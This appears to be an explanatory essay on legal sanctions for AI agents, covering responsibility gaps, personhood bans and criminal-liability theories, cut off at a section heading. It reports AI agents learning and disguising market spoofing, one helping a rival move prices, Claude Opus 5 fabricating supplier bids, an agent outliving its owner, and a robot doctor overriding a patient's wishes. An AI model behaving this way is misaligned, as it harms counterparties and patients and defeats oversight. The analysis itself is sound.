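# Can AI Systems Be Punished or Confined? Legal Sanctions, Deterrence and Software Sandboxes

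## What legal sanctions are for, and what an AI agent is

A legal sanction is any adverse measure the law imposes for breaking its rules, such as a fine, a prison term or the loss of a licence. Legislatures devised these sanctions for human beings and later adapted some to companies. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step human direction. Such agents now write software, make purchases and do market research on people's behalf. Legal scholars and computer scientists are therefore debating whether the law could sanction the software itself. Proposals include taking away an agent's funds or computing power, confining it to a restricted software environment, suspending it and deleting it.

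### The trading agent

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, use a case from finance. A firm tells an AI trading agent to maximise profit and lets it trade without human approval. From market data and the results of its own trades, the agent learns to use spoofing, a form of market manipulation. It buys some shares, then places more buy orders just below the best current bid. Other traders see what looks like demand and bid the price up. The agent keeps moving its orders so that they stay close to the market but nobody fills them. It then sells its shares at the higher price and cancels the orders. Nobody at the firm intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it.

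A learning agent has shown this behaviour in a simulation. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built a simulated stock market with about a thousand simple trading programs and first added a trader programmed to spoof in the way just described. Byrd then replaced that trader with a learning agent, whose reward was the money it made on each closed position minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. The agent discovered spoofing by itself, as the most profitable strategy open to it. Byrd had checked beforehand that spoofing would be profitable in this market, and the agent chose from only a few actions, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn to spoof but gives little evidence of how often this would happen. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which reviews work of this kind, also reports a model that learned to make its spoofing look like legitimate market making.

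The evidence on agents built on language models is more mixed so far. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) had the small language model Gemma 3 12B act as a bank's silver trader, with instructions to serve clients, manage risk and maximise profit. A rival bank's trader, whose lines came from the record of a real price-fixing lawsuit, repeatedly asked for help in moving the price. The agent traded in the requested direction on 3 of 60 occasions when the wording was neutral, and on 20 of 60 when the rival made the agent personally responsible for avoiding a loss. Unlike the agent in Nerantzi and Sartor's case, this one had someone urging it on, and the score counts trades regardless of the reason for them. Outside finance, *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made a record profit in a simulated vending-machine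 business while fabricating bids from suppliers.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that trading models might collude or manipulate markets "without the human manager's intention or awareness". This may not have happened in real markets yet. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

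### The responsibility gap

Criminal law generally requires a wrongful act and a guilty mind, according to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers. In the trading case, the firm's staff had no guilty mind. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before anyone fills it, and the regulator's guidance excludes trading that is merely reckless. Byrd infers that inadvertent spoofing by a learning agent may therefore break no rule. The agent in the trading case did select manipulation as a means to profit. Nerantzi and Sartor count that as intention in the technical sense, but they hold that the agent lacks the moral capacities criminal law expects of an offender.

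A responsibility gap is a harm of this sort for which existing rules offer no fair way to hold either the AI system or any human responsible. Just Security calls it an accountability gap, and *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) calls it a liability gap. A computer's involvement does not by itself create a responsibility gap. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed, investigators used digital records to trace a spoofing program to the British trader Navinder Sarao. The blame was easy to place because the program carried out a strategy that Sarao had chosen.

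The gap concerns blame more than money, because strict liability and product liability rules in civil law already make a company pay for harm without proof of fault. Its size also depends on what counts as foreseeable. A bank that now deploys a profit-only trading agent can read Byrd's experiment and its own regulator's warning, and some scholars argue that releasing an agent known to be unpredictable is itself negligent. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that foreseeing an abstract possibility of harm is not foreseeing a particular crime, and that criminal law would have to compromise its principle of culpability to treat the two as the same. Their reply is sound for crimes of intent such as market manipulation. It is weaker for offences that require only negligence, where the gap should narrow as evidence accumulates.

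A responsibility gap can also open when the people behind an agent are gone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does harm, nobody can be found responsible, however broadly the law defines fault.

### What sanctions are for

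A sanction becomes a punishment when it also condemns the one who bears it for a wrong. A fine after a conviction for theft is a punishment, while a late fee of the same amount on a tax return is only a sanction. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from this difference, because the various purposes of sanctions require very different things of whoever is sanctioned.

Retribution means giving wrongdoers what they deserve, and it presupposes a capacity for guilt, which takes more than intention. Small children act intentionally, yet criminal law does not punish them, because they cannot yet understand moral reasons and act on them. Nerantzi and Sartor place AI agents in the same position, because an agent that maximises a numerical goal can respond only to reasons of self-interest. Their argument fits an agent like Byrd's better than a language model, which has at least learned from a great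 deal of human moral argument. Leibo and colleagues cite a weaker idea of retribution, that a sanction may satisfy a human need to see justice done. This depends on the victims' psychology and does not require the machine to be guilty.

Public condemnation is close to retribution, but its purpose is to declare to the community that the conduct was wrong. It needs an audience and, on the usual view, a target who can fairly be condemned. Convicting someone who is not morally culpable defames that person. It is doubtful that anyone can defame a trading program, so the usual reason for caution is weaker here, but there is also less point in condemning the program.

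Deterrence prevents breaches by making the expected penalty outweigh the expected gain. It works only on actors that have goals and change their choices when the expected penalty changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that human sanctions work through the actor's body, assets and feelings, that an AI agent has none of these in the conventional sense, and that punishing it after the event therefore has no demonstrated effect on what it does next. *How to Count AIs* (2026) counters that deterrence does not require fear or pain. It argues that incentives can influence an agent as long as it is goal-oriented, meaning that it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. This argument shows that deterrence is conceivable without feelings, but experiments are needed to establish whether any given agent treats a fine as an obstacle to its goal.

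Incapacitation removes the ability to offend, and it does not depend on the offender's state of mind. A prison confines an unrepentant and fearless inmate as well as any other. But incapacitation does require a body, or at least a location where somebody can hold the offender or cut off access. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds it unclear what punishment could mean for agents that have no bodies. For incapacitation the difficulty is practical, because software, unlike a prisoner, may be running in several places at once.

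Rehabilitation requires the ability to change, which AI systems plainly have. Leibo and colleagues suggest that reform may be the most important function of a sanction on an AI, because the sanction could act as corrective feedback. Byrd made a correction of this kind in later runs of his experiment by cutting the agent's reward whenever a separately trained detector recognised spoofing. The agent learned to trade profitably without spoofing, though it made less money. However, this was engineering during training, with no breach of the law and no sentence, and a court that ordered the same change would be ordering a repair.

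Restitution compensates the victim for their loss, and it requires only assets or an insurer. The agent's state of mind is irrelevant, but the agent legally has no assets, because the money in its trading account belongs to the firm. The common objection to sanctioning machines, that they cannot suffer or feel guilty, is therefore a strong objection to retribution and condemnation but does not apply to incapacitation or restitution.

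### What an AI agent consists of

A court that tried to seize the trading agent would find several things, often held by different parties, although the word "agent" suggests a single thing with a boundary, like a person. If the agent runs on a large language model, its core is a set of model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them exactly, but they do nothing until a computer runs them. Each running copy is an instance with its own task and context, and a popular model may have many instances running at once for unrelated customers.

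An ordinary program surrounds the instance. It supplies the instructions, keeps a record of earlier interactions, and connects the model to tools such as an order-entry system, along with the passwords and accounts those tools need. Most of what makes this agent a trader is in that program. Without the brokerage account, the same weights can still draft letters for somebody else.

Ownership follows the same joints. Leibo and colleagues describe agents as assemblies, with a base model from one company, further training from another and data from a third. Just Security separates the creator of a model, the operator that offers its own model to the public, the integrator that builds somebody else's model into a service, and the user. In the trading case the bank might be the integrator, while an AI developer holds the weights and a cloud company owns the machines. (An agent of Byrd's type is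 much simpler, and a bank could own all of it.)

Each sanction affects only some of these parts. A fine takes money from the account, and therefore from the bank. Confinement and suspension act on the instance and the surrounding program. Retraining changes the weights, which the bank may have no power to do, and it changes them for every other customer using the same version. Deleting the weights would also end the work of instances that have done nothing wrong, and it fails if a copy survives elsewhere. In Margolin's simulation, the agent's instructions stated that agents of the same model also ran the other banks' desks, so any two that colluded would have shared one set of weights.

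### Human sanctions and their proposed counterparts

Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists the measures a sanctions-based approach to AI would need: disabling or deregistering agents that break the law, barring them from certain activities, confiscating their assets, and modifying or destroying them. Leibo and colleagues add control over access to communication networks, compulsory bank accounts that deactivate when empty, and forced payment for computing power. The table pairs these proposals with the human sanctions they resemble. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change, contact or consume, such as the jail in the FreeBSD operating system.

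| Human sanction | Proposed AI counterpart | Part it would touch | Purpose it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, confiscation | Loss of funds or of computing resources | Accounts; server capacity | Deterrence; restitution, if the money goes to the victim |
| Prison | Sandbox | Running instance and surrounding program | Incapacitation |
| Probation | Monitoring, with human approval for risky actions | Surrounding program | Partial incapacitation; deterrence, if monitoring alters the agent's choices |
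| Loss of a professional licence | Deregistration, or a bar on certain activities | Credentials and accounts | Incapacitation within one field; deterrence |
| Rehabilitation programme | Retraining | Weights; sometimes instructions and memory | Rehabilitation |
| Execution | Deletion | Weights and every copy; program and memory | Permanent incapacitation; retribution or condemnation, if a machine can deserve either |

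Suspension falls between the sandbox and deletion. It stops a system but keeps its weights and state, so a court can reverse a mistaken suspension. The market-wide kill switches that Breeden raised as a possible safeguard do not belong in the table. A sanction responds to a particular party's breach, whereas these switches would halt every trader at once, including law-abiding ones.

Kolt has three doubts about the whole list. Developers and users may be unwilling to build in sanctions that could lose them business, an agent more capable than its overseers may be impossible to disable, and nobody knows whether the threat of such measures would deter an agent whose motivations differ from those of people and companies. The first two problems would also defeat a sandbox, while the third concerns only deterrence.

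### Where the law starts from

A legal person is an entity, human or not, that can hold rights, duties and property and can be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and since 2017 so is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, but AI systems are not. In the United States, as *Operational Agency* (2026) points out, the capacity to be sued is a threshold question in federal civil procedure, and federal criminal law likewise requires a "person" to charge. A claim against the trading agent would therefore fail before a court examined what the agent did.

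Today's sanctions therefore apply to people and companies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Criminal cases are harder. When an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. *Operational Agency* treats the case as a warning that blame may fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had. The case is an imperfect illustration because the driver had been watching a streaming device, but the legal point holds. Courts usually hold a company criminally liable by attributing an employee's guilty mind to it, and in the trading case no employee has one.

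There are four positions on cases like this. The first, which also underlies bans on AI personhood, is that only people and companies should answer for what AI systems do, and that the law should adjust their duties to close the gap. Others argue that criminal law could treat an AI system itself as an offender, much as it came to treat companies. Nerantzi and Sartor want a separate regime, outside criminal law, that would deter AI agents by adding penalties to the gains and losses they calculate, without blaming them. The fourth position is that a dangerous system should be confined or switched off because it is dangerous, regardless of guilt or incentives.

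## The view that only people and companies should answer for AI

Many lawyers, AI researchers and legislators want people and companies to remain responsible for the harm their AI systems do. They oppose making AI systems legal persons, or imposing sanctions on them, because they expect this would benefit the humans behind the systems and hurt the victims.

### The liability shield

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant gave this argument its best-known form in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They point out that legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and that a legislature can give any part of it to anything it likes, including an AI system. But they think creating an AI legal person would not serve human beings. People could use it to escape liability for what it does on their behalf. And if an AI person acting alone violated someone's rights, it may have no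 money to compensate the victim, and no court could jail it.

Suppose the firm could register its trading agent as a legal person. The firm gives the agent a modest fund, collects most of the profits as fees and leaves just enough to keep it trading. When the regulator discovers the spoofing, the agent is the defendant. It pays the little it has and goes bankrupt, and the firm registers another. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Brakel (2026) compares this to a company that sets up a foreign subsidiary to take risks it would not take itself and then lets the subsidiary fail. Brakel adds that an army might blame a war crime on its weapon in the same way.

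Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that propped up the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money and left banks and metal brokers with large losses. The creditors sued the member governments, but Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts.

An AI person could protect a company more than the ordinary subsidiaries it can already use, because a subsidiary normally has human directors, whom a prosecutor can charge if they knew about the manipulation. But a legislature could limit that protection by refusing to register an AI person without adequate capital or insurance, or by keeping the firm liable alongside the agent. The argument of Bryson, Diamantis and Grant is therefore very strong against a status that replaces human liability, but much weaker against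 one that supplements it.

Opponents of AI personhood doubt that legislatures would draft so carefully. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) warn in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that talk of robot rights could make AI companies immune from accountability. Companies have tried related defences. A fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. According to Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, the company replied that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product liability law did not apply because the chatbot was a service. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers", which Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, reads as very close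 to a claim of AI personhood.

In May 2025 the judge accepted neither defence. The fear about companies' motives is reasonable, but the court was able to refuse these defences without any new law. Keeping the company liable does not guarantee payment, however. According to State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026), the chatbot's maker was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026. People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company have to compete with its other creditors.

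### Companies with no human in charge

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) extend the argument from liability to rights in general. (Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, so this paper and Brakel's essay are not independent of each other.) They distinguish natural personhood, which human beings have because of what they are, from juristic personhood, which the law grants to bodies such as companies for convenience. Scholars traditionally credit the idea of juristic personhood to Pope Innocent IV, who reasoned in about 1250 that a monastery could hold certain rights although it had no soul.

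Hoel and Aguirre hold that an AI system would deserve natural personhood only if it had a unified conscious life that lasted over time and included real suffering and joy. They think the architecture of current systems makes consciousness unlikely. Even a conscious system might lack the single enduring subject that human personhood assumes, because one model runs as many instances at once.

They oppose juristic personhood for a different reason: they expect one right to lead to the next. Summarizing the paper in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) observes that companies have accumulated many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on influencing elections, and that an AI running a company would exercise all of them. AI systems can also argue for more rights themselves. Their forecast has mixed precedents. Companies did gain rights, but after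 centuries as legal persons they still cannot vote. Whether AI systems would gain more rights than companies have depends on how persuasive they become and how readily people come to see them as human.

Hoel and Aguirre's objection to machine-run companies, which they call machine corporations or M-corps, does not depend on the slippery slope argument. Markovic (2026) sets out their reasoning in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. Any company may be tempted to break a rule when the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Managers of a human-run company also have to consider that one of them might go to prison. An M-corp has nobody to imprison, so the worst it can face is a fine or dissolution, and it might soften even those by moving its assets to sister companies.

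Proof would also be difficult. An M-corp has no employees whose intentions could count as its own, so prosecutors would have to search reasoning logs that might run to billions of documents. Some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find hard to read. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) had made a similar case years earlier. It predicted that companies controlled by algorithms would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human-run competitors, and pointed out that a company can move quickly to a more lenient jurisdiction.

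The comparison somewhat overstates how well the threat of prison deters human-run companies. The threat works only if prosecutors can prove a particular manager's guilt, and in the trading case they could not, even though the firm employed many people. An M-corp removes the deterrent in the other cases, where somebody did know of the wrongdoing.

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a law for companies run by AI agents. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes an entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits within a "regulatory sandbox", meaning a supervised trial under special rules rather than software confinement. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported in November that the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature, and that it would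 exempt many of these companies' filings from the state's disclosure law. By then, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee had written to Delaware's governor to request documents about the plan, as TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) noted. Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" is more cautious and, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, still requires a human representative.

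Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have a named person who truly controls it and answers for its conduct. They would also register AI agents, tie each to a human supervisor, and ban reasoning that people cannot read. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. This is a large gap, because a hired figurehead who knows nothing about the business has no guilty mind. Nobody could be convicted under the rule unless it also made failure to supervise an offence in itself.

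### Electronic persons and the state bans

Legislators have argued about AI personhood since February 2017, when the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics. The Parliament raised the possibility of eventually treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Its aim was compensation, and it did not propose blaming robots or giving them rights for their own sake.

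The reaction was still hostile. In 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the European Commission. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and pointed out that a company has people who represent and direct it, while a robot may not. In a 2020 resolution on liability, the Parliament changed course and declared that AI systems have no legal personality. Ehrett notes that the Parliament has not returned to electronic personhood in later resolutions.

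US states have been moving towards outright bans on AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho passed the first ban that year, though its legislators were mostly worried about rivers and animals, and AI was almost an afterthought. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since become the fourth.

Newer bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin declare AI systems "non-sentient" and bar them from such things as marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for a harm. Under Ohio's House Bill 469, which had not become law by September 2026, no AI system "shall be granted the status of person or any form of legal personhood". Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told Kaste (*Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, 2026) that he wants to stop people and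 companies from shifting their culpability to AI. Public opinion seems to be on his side. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

The bans have changed little so far, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Their main effect is to prevent judges from recognising AI personhood in a future case. Markovic points out that the bans also do not cover machine-run companies, since an M-corp would be an ordinary company with software in charge. Ohio's bill would partly close that gap by barring AI systems from serving as corporate officers or managers.

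AI Frontiers objects that broad bans rule out useful experiments along with harmful ones. The bans treat a narrow status that only imposed duties the same as a right to vote, although the two would have very different effects. Lawrence Solum, who wrote a pioneering article on AI personhood three decades ago, told Kaste that the law could recognise AI systems as limited-purpose persons that own shares and defend lawsuits. But he would not hold today's models criminally liable, because they lack the capacities of a moral being.

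The objection that bans on AI personhood close off future options is fair but modest, because a legislature that passes a ban can still create a limited form of personhood later. A bigger weakness is that the bans stop people and companies from shifting liability to an AI but don't make anyone else liable. If no human was at fault under the existing rules, a ban doesn't help the victim.

### Liability without intention

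Civil law has several ways to make people pay for harm they did not intend, the most general of which is negligence. In California, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care", according to a bill analysis by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. A court that applied this rule to the trading firm would ask what a careful firm would have done. A careful firm might have tested the agent in a simulated market before release, or installed a spoofing detector like the one Byrd used. The trading firm's good intentions would not excuse it, but the claimant would have to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable.

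Employment law also makes employers liable for carelessly hiring a dangerous person or failing to supervise an employee who needs it, even if the employee acted for private reasons. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to choose a suitable model, limit its permissions, keep logs and intervene when something in them looks wrong.

Vicarious liability goes further by making an employer pay for wrongs an employee commits in the course of work, even if the employer was careful. The employer is not liable when the employee pursues a purpose of their own. *How to Count AIs* cites a California decision that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault, because the assault fell outside the scope of the job. The trading agent would fall within that scope, because it manipulated the market to make money for the firm. However, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential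 summary of US law, classes a computer program as an instrument, not an agent in the legal sense. A court would have to extend the rule by analogy or hold the firm directly liable as the user of a faulty instrument.

Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm regardless of how careful it was. An undated essay for the Future of Life Institute argues that this is fair for technologies that behave predictably, but less fair for systems that keep learning after a customer buys them, because the manufacturer can no longer control what they experience. That concern is reasonable for manufacturers but weaker for a firm that runs the agent itself and takes the profit. Strict liability can also do some good even when extra care would not help, because a firm that must pay for every accident has a reason to use the agent less, or not at all.

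Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", in the words of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts rightly calls the prohibition narrow, because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The trading firm could not argue that its agent caused the harm autonomously, but it could still make its better argument, that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

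Human liability is weakest in criminal law. In September 2026, the Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a law under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The law would help convict a defendant who committed a crime through an AI system and then blamed the system, but not the trading firm's staff, who had no guilty mind and so have no need to blame the agent.

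Prosecutors in Florida are approaching the same limit. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over how a man had allegedly used the chatbot to plan a mass shooting. Uthmeier said that if the chatbot had been a person, "we would be charging them with murder". He was still investigating when Kaste reported on the case in May.

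The alleged gunman can answer for the killings, so this is not a complete responsibility gap, but it is unclear whether anyone else shares the guilt. A human adviser who knew what the advice was for would be an accomplice. To convict OpenAI on the same basis, prosecutors would ordinarily need to show that its staff had that knowledge, for example because employees read and ignored warnings. If they can, human liability will have worked as its defenders say it should. If nobody at the company knew, prosecutors could not charge anyone there with murder in place of Uthmeier's hypothetical person, and would be left with lesser offences based on carelessness.

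### The employee who kills

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib give the main reply to this position in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a legal system that can hold only employers liable. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, the law could sanction Wal-Mart but not the employee.

They agree that Wal-Mart should sometimes pay, for example if a manager ordered or rewarded the killing, or if the company skipped an easy check. Usually none of this is true. The employee has private reasons that no job interview would reveal, and the company cannot watch every employee all the time. The employee already knows the plan and can prevent the murder simply by not committing it. A law that did not apply to the employee would leave out the person best able to prevent the killing.

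The authors think AI agents are in the employee's position. Training rewards a model for its answers, and the model generalises from those rewards in ways its developer cannot fully see, just as a puppy scolded in the living room may conclude that the same behaviour is allowed in the bedroom. Further training on long problems with checkable answers teaches it to persist, try other routes and get around obstacles. So even a careful operator may not know what the agent will do, and checking each of its decisions would cost more than the agent saves. Some operators are also dead or abroad, and others are judgment-proof, which means they cannot pay what a court awards and so have little to fear from a claim.

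The example is persuasive partly because murderers deserve punishment, so letting one go free seems outrageous. But the authors' argument is not meant to depend on what anyone deserves. A case without a guilty mind gives a different impression. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation tests AI systems, told Kaste that a trained AI is like a trained dog, which will sometimes disobey. When a dog bites a visitor, the law makes the owner pay. Few people find that perverse, even though the dog was best placed to prevent the bite. A court may order a dangerous dog destroyed, but it does so as a precaution rather than a punishment.

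The analogy also assumes that the agent has something to lose. An employee has a home, savings, a family and years of freedom ahead, and prison threatens all of these without the employer's involvement. Most AI agents have none of them. The trading agent owns nothing, so the firm would pay its fine. If a court shuts the agent down, the firm can start a new instance. AI Frontiers replies that an agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, and so could respond to losing them. That may be true of an agent that treats the resources as means to its own ends, but the owner would still bear the loss.

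Operators can also control software much better than employers can control employees. To some extent, an operator can copy an AI agent a thousand times and test each copy with a different temptation, record every step of its work, and retrain all the copies overnight. Wal-Mart cannot do these things with its job applicants or employees. Agents act quickly and in great numbers, which limits how closely operators can supervise them, but the comparison with human staff exaggerates this limit.

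Finally, Wal-Mart would normally not be vicariously liable for the murderous employee, because the murder serves no purpose of the company's. The trading agent, however, was doing what its firm wanted, which was to make a profit. When an agent does harm in the course of its assigned task, the firm that set the task is a natural defendant, and taking back the profit removes the firm's reason to tolerate the behaviour.

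The Wal-Mart argument is much stronger for agents that have something like a life outside the firm. The self-funding agent that Leibo and colleagues imagine, still running years after its owner's death, has resources, a continuing goal and no employer. An AI system in sole charge of a company would come close. Salib and Goldstein (2026) extend the point to far more powerful systems. They model humans and AI systems under present law as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They argue that giving AI systems rights to hold property and make contracts would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. Their model assumes AI systems that have lasting goals and are strong enough to threaten people, so it has little bearing on a bank's trading software, which the operator can switch off.

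### What evidence would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts. After a serious incident, investigators could ask whether the operator had skipped a reasonably priced precaution. If operators usually had, then they are the right people to put pressure on. If firms with good testing, tight permissions and constant monitoring still had serious incidents about as often as careless firms, that would count against the human-only view.

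Court records from California should also be informative, provided that researchers note why claimants lose. If claimants repeatedly lose because they cannot prove the harm was foreseeable, that would show that negligence law leaves a gap. The obvious remedy would be strict liability, which still falls on people and companies. If claimants lose because they cannot identify the operator, or because the operator has no money, the remedies would instead be registration and insurance. Only a substantial number of harms from agents with no living owner, or with owners beyond any court's reach, would suggest that no form of human liability could work.

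Delaware's trial, if it goes ahead, would allow a comparison between AI-run and human-run companies that face the same fines. According to AI Frontiers, AI-run companies might soon provide such evidence. But if regulators kept the records confidential, nobody outside the state government could check whether the AI-run companies had broken the law more often.

If human liability failed, that would not show that sanctions on AI systems work better. To show that, an experimenter would need to run the same agent under two regimes, one that penalizes only its operator and one that also penalizes the agent, and find fewer breaches under the second. The operator would have to be equally careful under both. Otherwise, there might be fewer breaches because the operator had noticed that the agent's losses were also their own and taken more care.

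## The view that AI systems could be punished as offenders

Some legal scholars would let a criminal court convict the AI system itself. Most of them argue by analogy to companies, which courts convict of crimes even though a company has no mind apart from the people in it. These scholars see no reason in principle to exempt software. Gabriel Hallevy would apply existing criminal law to AI systems largely unchanged, while Ying Hu would write a new criminal code for robots. Christina Mulligan is concerned mainly with what victims feel. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch made the most careful case for punishing AI, but they concluded that the law should not do so.

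### Hallevy's three models

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three ways to assign guilt when an AI system carries out a crime. Under "perpetration via another", a person uses the system as an instrument, much as an adult might send a small child to deliver drugs, and only the person is guilty. The "natural probable consequence" model mainly applies to a person who planned one crime but whose system committed a different one. Under "direct liability", the system is the offender because it meets every requirement of the offence. A court could combine the models and convict both the human and the machine.

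In the trading case the firm planned no crime, so only direct liability would produce a conviction. That requires an act and a guilty mind, and Hallevy finds both in machines. Giannini's *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* traces the argument through Hallevy's later work. In this account, any outward performance counts as an act, whether or not a will lies behind it, so even a simple machine can act. A system is aware if it absorbs facts through its sensors and then combines them into a general picture. Hallevy's example is a robot guard that notices a movement, asks who is there and compares the answer with its records. It never falls asleep, so he rates its awareness above a human guard's. Courts already presume that a person who foresaw a result as very likely and went ahead anyway intended it, and Hallevy applies the same presumption to machines.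 A chess program passes this test when it plays a move that it has calculated will probably win.

The trading agent places its false orders because it has learned that the price will probably rise, so it would also pass Hallevy's test. But the test is too easy to pass. When a court finds that an adult foresaw the result, it can normally assume that the adult, unlike a small child, also understood right and wrong. The chess program has no such understanding, and Hallevy's test does not require it.

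Hallevy would also convict machines of negligence. In one of his examples, a diagnostic system generalises badly from past cases and misses a disease, and the patient dies after the wrong treatment. Hallevy thinks the system could be guilty of negligent homicide if it was able to notice the relevant fact but didn't, and a reasonable person would have. Most people would call the system a defective product, and it is hard to see what a conviction adds to that description.

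Hallevy also applies ordinary criminal sentences to machines. Deleting the software replaces the death penalty, and barring it from operating for a fixed period replaces prison. A convicted system could do community service by working for the public. It could pay a fine if it had money, and otherwise work off the fine. His later book also covers suspended sentences and probation.

Hallevy accepts that retribution and deterrence would be useless against the machine itself, though they may still be worth pursuing against humans who took part in the offence. That leaves rehabilitation, in which further learning leads the system to better decisions, and incapacitation as a last resort for systems that do not improve. If these are the only aims left, the case for a criminal trial is much weaker, because a regulator can order a repair or take a dangerous product off the market without proving that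 the product intended anything.

Hallevy also wants to ease people's fear of AI robots, and suggests in *I, Robot- I, Criminal* that they are afraid mostly because criminal law does not apply to robots. That may be so, but a conviction would reassure a sensible person only if it made the robots safer.

### Hu's code for robots

Hu (2019) thinks that Hallevy never explains which machines he means or why criminal law is the right tool for them. Hu's *Robot Criminals* therefore limits liability to "smart robots" that meet three conditions. The robot must be able to make nontrivial moral decisions. It must be able to communicate these decisions to humans, including the alternatives it had and the weight it gave each. Its owners must also let it act without immediate human supervision.

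*Robot Criminal Liability Revisited* (Hu, 2018) describes a robot doctor that might qualify. The robot weighs the costs and benefits of each procedure for its patients. It deliberately withholds resuscitation from a dying man, against his wishes and his family's, because it calculates only a 0.1% chance that he would live another week. This is more troubling than a misdiagnosis because the robot considered the right question and overrode the patient's decision about his own life.

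Byrd's trading agent fails two of Hu's conditions. It was trained only to make money, so it did not weigh moral considerations, and it could not explain its decisions. An agent built on a language model can discuss the ethics of spoofing, but a court would still have to establish that its explanation was the real basis for its decision and not a plausible story composed afterwards.

Hu's code could hold robots to higher standards than people, for example by making them liable for failing to help someone when a human bystander would have no legal duty to. Manufacturers and trainers would commit an offence of their own if they failed to take care that their robots met the code's minimum standard. Giannini argues that this is difficult to square with one of Hu's reasons for a separate code, which is that robots can act in ways no human could. That makes it harder to blame humans for not preventing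 those acts.

Critics object that a robot's moral principles come from its makers and are not its own. Hu replies with a theory that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed for groups such as companies. On their account, an agent is responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the considerations that bear on the choice, and controls which option it takes. Hu argues that a robot which applies what it learned to new situations has enough control. This partly answers the objection, since people also get most of their morals from others. It is harder to establish whether a given system understands the considerations or only produces suitable sentences about them, and an analogy with companies cannot settle this because companies contain people who understand.

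Hu expects prosecuting the robot to have practical benefits, such as helping to find guilty humans. Innocent owners and developers would want to cooperate with investigators, and they would install safeguards to avoid losing the robot. But these effects all depend on what the humans stand to lose, so a penalty on the owner would achieve the same without putting the robot on trial.

Hu's list of sentences resembles Hallevy's, with two differences. Hu treats rewriting the robot's moral algorithms as the equivalent of a hospital order, which sends a mentally ill offender for treatment. And an insurance fund pays the fine, so a robot that owns nothing can still be fined, but everyone who pays into the fund bears the punishment.

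### The cases Abbott and Sarch have in mind

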